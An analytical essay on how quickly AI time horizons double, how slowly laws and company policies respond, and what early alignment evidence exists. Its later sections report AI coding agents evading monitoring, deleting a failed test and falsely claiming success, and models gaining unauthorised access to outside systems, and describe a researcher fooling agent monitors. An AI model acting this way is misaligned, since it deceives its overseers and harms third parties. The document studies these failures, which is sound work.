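A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its time horizon. The exponent b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, so b is about 0.86. If the same curve held for a model with a 24-hour horizon, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

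### From seven months to 3.6

The table gives METR's successive estimates, with the growth each implies during a one-year response lag.

| Published | What the estimate covers | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025, 170 tasks | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023, 228 tasks | 131 days (about 4 months) | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024, 228 tasks | 89 days (about 3 months) | 17-fold |
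| November 2026 | Enlarged set with much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These figures cover different years and different tasks, so they do not show the doubling time shrinking steadily from one publication to the next. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. So about half of the drop from 196 to 131 days comes from leaving out the years before 2023. The rest comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5.

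Growth sped up after 2023 on both sets of tasks. It is less clear whether it sped up again during 2026, because the November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between the two January figures. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

### The speed is better known than the level

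METR measures a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded at it, which ignores those who failed. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, so the other 26 times are estimates. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

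An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time, just as consistently missing most COVID-19 infections did not affect their measured growth rate. But an error in only the long tasks would, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than its figures show.

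Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved, because the best models now fail few tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at the November rate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

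A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made models seem to improve quickly while they crossed that range, but METR's revised figures show faster growth afterwards. Horizons doubled every 5.7 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes), then every 3.7 months up to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later (320 minutes).

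### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The doubling time could shrink further if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect at one of the leading developers. From August to October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

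METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

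The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies'. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

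Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The unreleased models matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Anyone relying on public models may therefore detect an acceleration late.

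If the central estimate is right, an institution that takes a year to respond now faces as much AI progress in that time as it would have faced in two years before October 2025. At the ends of METR's range, that year would equal 1.3 or 3 years at the old pace. METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold that it reviews in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

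The acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

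### What is doubling?

An institution worried about AI could track how capable the systems are, how many people use them, or how long it will be before one causes serious harm. Capability can double every year even if nobody adopts the new systems, and a single use can be enough to cause that harm.

The same three clocks apply to AI. The first is what models can do in tests, which time horizons measure. The second is use in the world, which depends on how many people and organisations rely on AI, and for what. The third is the time left. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months measures only the first clock, and it gives the speed of the hazard only if the other two keep pace.

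### Do the tests match real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares test horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizons expected from the models' test scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's comparison gets the expected horizons by converting scores on a general capability index into METR's units, so they are not METR's own measurements.

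Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents were completing tasks of only about 12 minutes at 80% success.

The gap looks smaller at 50% success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If those tasks resemble the ones in Naam's comparison, the 50% horizon is a little under two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Task length also seems to matter less than task type. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

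Some of the gap may come from whose time the researchers measured. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix faults in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A job that takes a contractor a day might take a maintainer an hour. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own researchers' speed, this difference could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap.

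Real work also includes tasks that nobody can do, whereas a person had completed each task in METR's original set at least once. If more than a fifth of the tasks in an office were impossible, no model could reach 80% success there.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that METR's own 80% horizons are also too long, by roughly tenfold. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The analysis concludes that this changes forecast dates by at most about a year.

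### What a 33-fold overestimate changes

A tenfold error requires a correction of only a year because ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the November rate. If tests always overstate real horizons 33-fold, or about five doublings, horizons on real work reach any given length about 18 months later than horizons on tests, and grow just as fast. A constant gap therefore adds to the time left but leaves the lag ratio unchanged.

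Naam argues that the gap is widening, and this would be more important. If the gap itself grows exponentially, the growth rates subtract:

1 ÷ doubling time in real work = 1 ÷ doubling time in tests − 1 ÷ doubling time of the gap

The table shows this calculation for tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). It starts from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and, for illustration, applies the 33-fold gap to it, although Naam's figure is for 80% success. The dates are extrapolations of the trend.

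| Gap between tests and real work | Doubling time in real work | Growth in a one-year lag | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 10-fold | September 2027 |
| 33-fold, constant | 3.6 months | 10-fold | March 2029 |
| 33-fold, doubling every year | 5.1 months | 5-fold | March 2030 |
| 33-fold, doubling every six months | 9 months | 2.5-fold | August 2032 |

In the last row, an institution with a one-year lag has a lag ratio of 1.3 instead of 3.3. That is a much easier problem, so it matters a lot whether Naam is right that the gap is growing.

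The evidence for this is still thin. Naam's comparison of growth at OpenAI covers June to October 2026, about long enough for test horizons to double once. Researchers may also have given their agents harder jobs over those months, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests that the gap is constant. But they warned that their experiments could not rule out slower progress on the full range of work in a software job.

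### Does harm wait for adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of AI's effects depends on how quickly people adopt it. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last stage is slow, as it was with electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from it because owners had to rearrange the whole building around the new motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

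Counting users can exaggerate adoption. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

If they are right, 3.6 months is the wrong doubling time for most harms. Suppose the number of hospitals that let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval doubles every two years. A regulator that takes a year to respond would then face 41% more of these hospitals than at the start of that year, however fast time horizons had grown. It would also have evidence from their mistakes while most hospitals still relied on doctors.

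The argument is weaker for AI systems that laboratories use themselves. A laboratory doesn't need to persuade the public, wait for a regulator or retrain a workforce before it uses a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than other teams'.

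The effect on researchers may be much larger than the effect on overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding about Anthropic:

1. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If better methods alone have doubled the overall pace, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses two to three times, to allow for uncertainty.
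2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up now has to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close, but such self-reports are weak evidence. Cotra's calculation is also uncertain because it relies on METR's uncertain figure. If the speed-up in methods were 1.3 times instead of two to three, the second step would give only 1.7 times. Cotra adds that the process could compound. Each doubling would then take less time than the last, and the fixed doubling times above would be too long.

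Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a laboratory is also an organisation with bottlenecks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and OpenAI says that people still choose its research priorities. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system could do irreversible harm from inside a laboratory, or would first need access and authority from people outside. Slow adoption protects everyone if the system needs that outside help, but otherwise the public could see little change in daily life until very late.

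### How much time is left?

People estimate the time left from forecasts because no test measures it directly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would do better to rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They think it would be extremely dangerous to let a misaligned system of this kind improve itself, so the arrival of such a system is one candidate for the point of no return.

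After METR's report on Anthropic, they all expected this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A version of their main model that they restricted to match METR's estimate gives February 2027, while extending the trend in researchers' self-reported speed-up gives mid-2028. Those dates are about three and twenty months after the forecast's publication in November 2026. A response that took a year would be in time under the second estimate but about nine months late under the first.

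The forecasts may all be wrong in the same direction, because most rely on METR's assessment of a single company. They also predict research ability, and an AI system that could do all of a laboratory's research would not necessarily be misaligned or able to escape control.

### Takeoff speeds

Writers on AI have long used the word *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last and bases the boundaries on what people would have time to do.

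| Takeoff | Length | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Governments can negotiate, experiment and build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | People can react, but mostly with the institutions and plans they already have |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nobody can deliberate, so the outcome depends on earlier preparation |

Bostrom's categories in effect compare the response lag with the time left. The 14.5 years that governments took to limit CFCs would fit inside a slow takeoff, but are about seven times the length of a moderate takeoff lasting two years. A defence against a fast takeoff would have to be in place beforehand, like the patch for the Slammer worm.

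Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures the speed of AI takeoff by economic growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a slow takeoff because AI slightly less capable than the most powerful systems should already be useful enough to transform the economy.

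Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years, as in the slow takeoff, would take growth of 19% a year. The lag ratio of an institution with a two-year lag would rise from less than 0.1 to 0.5, and then to 2 once output doubled every year.

The two definitions can classify the same events differently. If AI went from matching the best human researchers to outperforming experts at nearly everything between 2027 and 2028, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate. Christiano's classification would depend on when the economy responded. If economic output began to double within a year in 2028, the takeoff would be fast, because output has not come close to doubling since 2024. If companies took until the late 2030s to reorganise around AI, output could double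 over four years first, and the takeoff would be slow. In that case, economic growth would give plenty of warning of mass unemployment but no warning of an irreversible failure inside a laboratory in 2028.

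## How long do institutions take to respond to AI, and can they be made faster?

Recent AI laws and regulations took from two to more than three years to go from the first official step to taking effect, and the time horizons of AI models doubled five to nine times in those years. Companies can react sooner, but in 2026 just establishing that Anthropic might have crossed one of its own warning thresholds took about as long as one doubling. Preparing a response in advance has cut the delay in at least one case. The evidence for other remedies is thin, and some of them make mistakes more likely.

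### Laws and regulations

Nobody agrees on when the first usable evidence of danger from AI appeared, so the table measures each lag from an official proposal or notice or, in one row, from the launch of ChatGPT. This may understate the lags. The table also converts each lag into doublings of METR's time horizon in two ways. The first uses the doubling time METR measured for the period (196 days since 2019, or 131 days since 2023). The second uses the current doubling time of 3.6 months, to show how many doublings would occur during the same delay now.

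| Response | Counted from | Took effect | Lag | Doublings at the pace of the time | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 32 months | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| California's law on frontier AI | First bill, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | 5.3 | 6.3 |
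| US rule on remote access to chips | Request for comments, October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 months | 8.6 | 10.3 |

Most of the AI Act's 39 months was decision lag, because the European Parliament and the member governments had to agree on a text. Even then, most of its duties did not apply immediately. Bans on practices such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour applied from February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed in August 2025. Duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Duties for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028.

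The first of these postponements adds 16 months of implementation lag, during which time horizons would double 4.4 times at the current pace, growing about 22-fold. For hiring software, though, lag is probably better measured against growth in adoption than growth in capability. Capability growth suits the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill on frontier AI (the most capable models) in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Fifteen days is about a seventh of the doubling time, so officials can still get information quickly under a law that was slow to pass.

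The United States seemed to act much faster on a gap in its export controls. The controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The government made this change through an interim final rule, which can save months because it takes effect before the public comments on it.

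But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency behind the rule, had publicly asked for advice on this gap in October 2023. The response took 37 months from that request, almost as long as the AI Act took. A fast procedure saves time only after an agency has decided to act.

### The August threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually well documented because the company publishes regular risk reports and let METR examine its evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause.

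In its August 2026 report, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic concluded that neither had happened. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's best internal model could diagnose 62.8% of a set of past research problems, while the company thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would diagnose about 85%. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements.

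The pace of progress was much closer to the threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

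METR had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It reached this conclusion 113 days after 15 July, or 1.03 doublings at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

By 14 August, when the report came out, Anthropic's staff had noticed that the pace might have doubled, so their detection lag was at most 30 days, compared with the full 113 days for the public.

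The decision lag began when the company had to judge whether an estimate just under two counted as crossing the threshold, and it was still ongoing in November. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in the week of METR's review that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The implementation lag depends on projects that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. They include logging all critical AI development, using AI to check the logs for problems, and researching much stronger security. Mowshowitz judged from the August report that the company was not close to finishing all of them, which would make the work already late if the models did cross the threshold in July.

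An earlier declaration that the threshold had been crossed might not have changed much. Crossing it makes an outside review compulsory if the public report omits important information. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy contains no unconditional commitment to stop. The company had already decided not to release its strongest internal model but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

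### Was Anthropic wrong?

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its policy requires it to observe or expect a doubling, though the cause need only be plausible. Anthropic could therefore think a doubling plausible and still correctly conclude that its models had not met the threshold. METR also had later data. Brinsa reports that newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, and some of those models may not have existed in July.

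Anthropic treats the threshold as a possible early warning. According to Mowshowitz, the danger the company has in mind is automation that multiplies effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) by at least a thousand within a year. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company argues that the redacted details would help other laboratories go faster. If so, publishing them would shorten the public's detection lag but might also shorten the doubling time.

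Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up vary so widely that reviewers could not have distinguished 1.97 from 2, even if they had worked faster. But a company can decide in advance what it will do when the measurement is unclear.

### Deciding in advance

A *trigger* is a level of some measurement, fixed in advance, at which an institution has committed to take a stated action. For example, a ski resort might close a slope whenever more than 40 centimetres of snow falls overnight, so that the manager doesn't have to weigh the avalanche risk against a day's income in the morning. Triggers shorten the decision lag, and they also shorten the implementation lag if people use the time before the trigger is reached to prepare.

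Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are the best evidence that preparing in advance can speed up a response. In October 2024 the company described the filters and security measures it would need once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached that point, so it switched on the safeguards with the release. The work had taken months, but almost all of it was done before the decision. This is only one case, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to act because the safeguards let it keep selling the model.

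In February 2026, Anthropic handled an unclear measurement differently. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but found this increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required. Acting as if a model has crossed the threshold removes the need to settle whether it has, and a company can easily do this when the action is a report.

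Version 3.4 of the policy still has thresholds but no longer fixes how to measure whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify the tests in detail. This avoids tying the company to tests that turn out to be poor, but it also means that every possible crossing can start a new argument about the evidence, as happened in August.

### Testing by growth or by the calendar

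Several early company policies tied tests to growth in effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling and Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's 2024 revision, gives a growth rate of 35-fold a year. The time between tests is then

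interval = 12 months × log(growth between tests) ÷ log(35)

| Growth between tests | Interval at 35-fold a year | Interval if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI) | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind) | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |

Tests tied to growth in effective compute become more frequent when progress speeds up, so the detection lag, measured in doublings, does not grow. If tests were instead run every six months, effective compute would grow about sixfold between tests at the original pace, but 35-fold if progress became twice as fast.

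Anthropic had trouble with schedules based on both time and compute. Its first policy required tests every three months. After staff finished one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, which may have improved the tests. Anthropic also reported that its tests in one domain could not establish a planned safety margin. The margin was meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. At a growth rate of 35-fold a year, that increase would take about six months.

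Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, using information up to 30 days old. A report can therefore be seven months out of date, or nearly two doublings, just before the next one comes out. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This deadline does not limit how long the company can take to notice the greater risks.

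No schedule for testing models catches every kind of failure. According to a security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block help with weapons, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Eleven months is about three doublings at the current pace.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

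Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory can shorten the public's detection lag, because they can see results from unreleased models. So far this access has improved what evaluators find more than how fast they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal August report and appeared 67 days after the public version. METR's review of the research threshold drew on eleven weeks of access and took 83 days, but it also revealed how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two.

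Earlier reviews were not much faster. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI up to 16 March and came out in May.

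Evaluators inside a company can also find weaknesses before an AI model is able to exploit them. METR's June 2026 progress report describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

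Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and heavily redacts the report. If it wrongly concludes that a model has not crossed the threshold, the policy does not automatically require anyone to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, can ask for a review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. When a review is required, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. A reviewer who met that deadline in August would have finished about 60 days after 15 July, rather than 113 days after.

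### Helping officials keep up

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) warns that the technical information officials receive about AI may be months or even years out of date. It suggests that governments place staff near the leading laboratories, experiment with AI internally, or join agreements to share information with other countries. All of these should shorten the detection lag, but the paper does not measure by how much.

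The article is itself an example of the problem. In May 2026 it gave the doubling time of AI time horizons as seven months, although METR had estimated in January that the doubling time since 2023 was about four months.

AI tools could shorten the decision lag by helping officials read and draft. In 2025 the UK government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that the results nearly matched those of officials. But reading and drafting are only part of making a law. If they had taken a fifth of the AI Act's 39 months, a tool that made them ten times faster would have saved seven months, or about two doublings at the current pace, and the Act would still have taken 32 months.

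Faster paperwork can also leave people less time to think about each decision. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that it is easier to increase AI output than the human attention needed to check it. It cites a system at the US health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors refuse claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If officials approved AI-drafted decisions that quickly, they would shorten the decision lag mostly by no longer considering each case.

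### False alarms

An institution that responds to weaker evidence acts sooner but is wrong more often. Anthropic faces this problem when it monitors its own AI agents. Its first filter raises far more alarms than researchers can check, since they review only about 50 agent sessions a week by hand. A second filter cuts the false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real ones, according to Mowshowitz.

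How sensitive an alarm should be depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. If the response works, acting is worthwhile when

chance of danger > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting when the chance of danger is above about 5%. If the two do equal harm, the chance has to be above 50%. An unnecessary outside review does little harm, so even a small chance that a model has crossed a threshold may justify one. Halting a large training run unnecessarily does much more harm, so it needs stronger evidence.

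Graded responses therefore make it easier to act early. WHO had no intermediate alert when Ebola spread in 2014, and Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier, less demanding thresholds might be sensible. The formula also assumes that people take each new alarm as seriously as the last, which may not hold after several false alarms.

### Rules that fix early mistakes in place

The AI Act is better in one respect because it took so long. The Commission's original text had no rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had adopted that text within 18 months, the Act would have become law in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators would then have had to start again to cover the most important AI systems of the next few years. Because they were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, they could add rules for these models to the same law.

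Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed California's first bill, which applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The veto delayed regulation by more than a year, and the law that followed was narrower.

Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a regulator update the details. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that number without a new law, so correcting it if it is wrong should take much less than another 39 months.

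### Triggers that change when reached

A trigger saves no time if the institution reopens the decision when the measurement gets close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with plans for itself and industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. By 8 July, it had released four more versions of the policy.

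Mowshowitz expects more changes of this kind. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it, and if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing one, to act anyway. In both cases the company relies on its judgement at the time, so the decision lag returns.

Predicting when a company will announce that its AI has crossed a capability threshold partly means predicting how the company will apply its own rules. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives Google DeepMind a roughly 30% chance of reporting by late 2027 that it has crossed either its threshold for accelerating AI research or its threshold for automating it. Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had reached neither.

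Forbidding all changes would discourage companies from making strict rules, because they could never relax them. Mowshowitz accepts this, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a model that is about to cross the threshold. One way to do this would be to apply any change only from the next model onwards. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but it would have to act on the old one first.

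## Does evidence about alignment arrive early enough to act on?

AI models already misbehave often enough for researchers to study how it happens, which gives some early warning. But people may still disagree about what the evidence means when AI systems are close to the level where a failure would be irreversible. A model may behave well in a test because it is well aligned, or only because it detected that it was being tested.

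### How early is early enough?

*Decisive evidence* is evidence strong enough that the institution concerned would act on it. If a landlord won't repair the roof until water drips onto a tenant's bed, a damp patch in the attic is evidence of a leak but isn't decisive.

Suppose that misaligned AI becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability. Capability keeps doubling while an institution responds, so the decisive evidence has to come from a system no more capable than

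dangerous level × 2^(−response lag ÷ doubling time)

If the response takes one doubling time, the evidence has to come from a system half as capable as the dangerous one. The table uses the current doubling time of 3.6 months. For illustration, its last column assumes that AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours).

| Response lag | Doublings during the lag | Evidence must come from a system at or below | Time horizon of that system |
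|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.8 | A little over half the dangerous level | 95 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | A tenth | 17 hours |
| 39 months, as for the EU AI Act | 10.8 | Less than a thousandth | 5.5 minutes |

Public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours. On this assumption, an institution that takes a year to respond would have needed decisive evidence by now. A legislature as slow as the EU's would have needed that evidence from a model only slightly better than the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

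Nobody knows the dangerous level, or whether time horizon is the right way to measure it. The required lead also depends on the doubling time. If horizons on real work double only every nine months, institutions that take a year to respond need evidence by the time horizons reach about 40% of the dangerous level, instead of a tenth. If progress speeds up and the doubling time halves to 1.8 months, they need it at a hundredth.

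The calculation assumes that the first usable evidence is decisive. If people spend 3.6 months arguing about what it means before acting, the evidence has to come from a system half as capable as the one the calculation gives.

### Misbehaviour in present models

Models can show bad tendencies without being dangerous. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of the sessions, and severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that the agents reviewing their code had approved it. Each rate amounts to about 170 sessions, enough to look for patterns in when and why agents behave this way.

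Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

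Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August 2026 while preparing material for METR. The incident happened in January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months, or two doublings, before anyone noticed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

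### How fast can researchers fix a known failure?

Early evidence helps more if a fix follows quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and revealing private information.

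Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received the model's score on several tests of the failure. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. A separate AI monitor rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used the test questions. Methods that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

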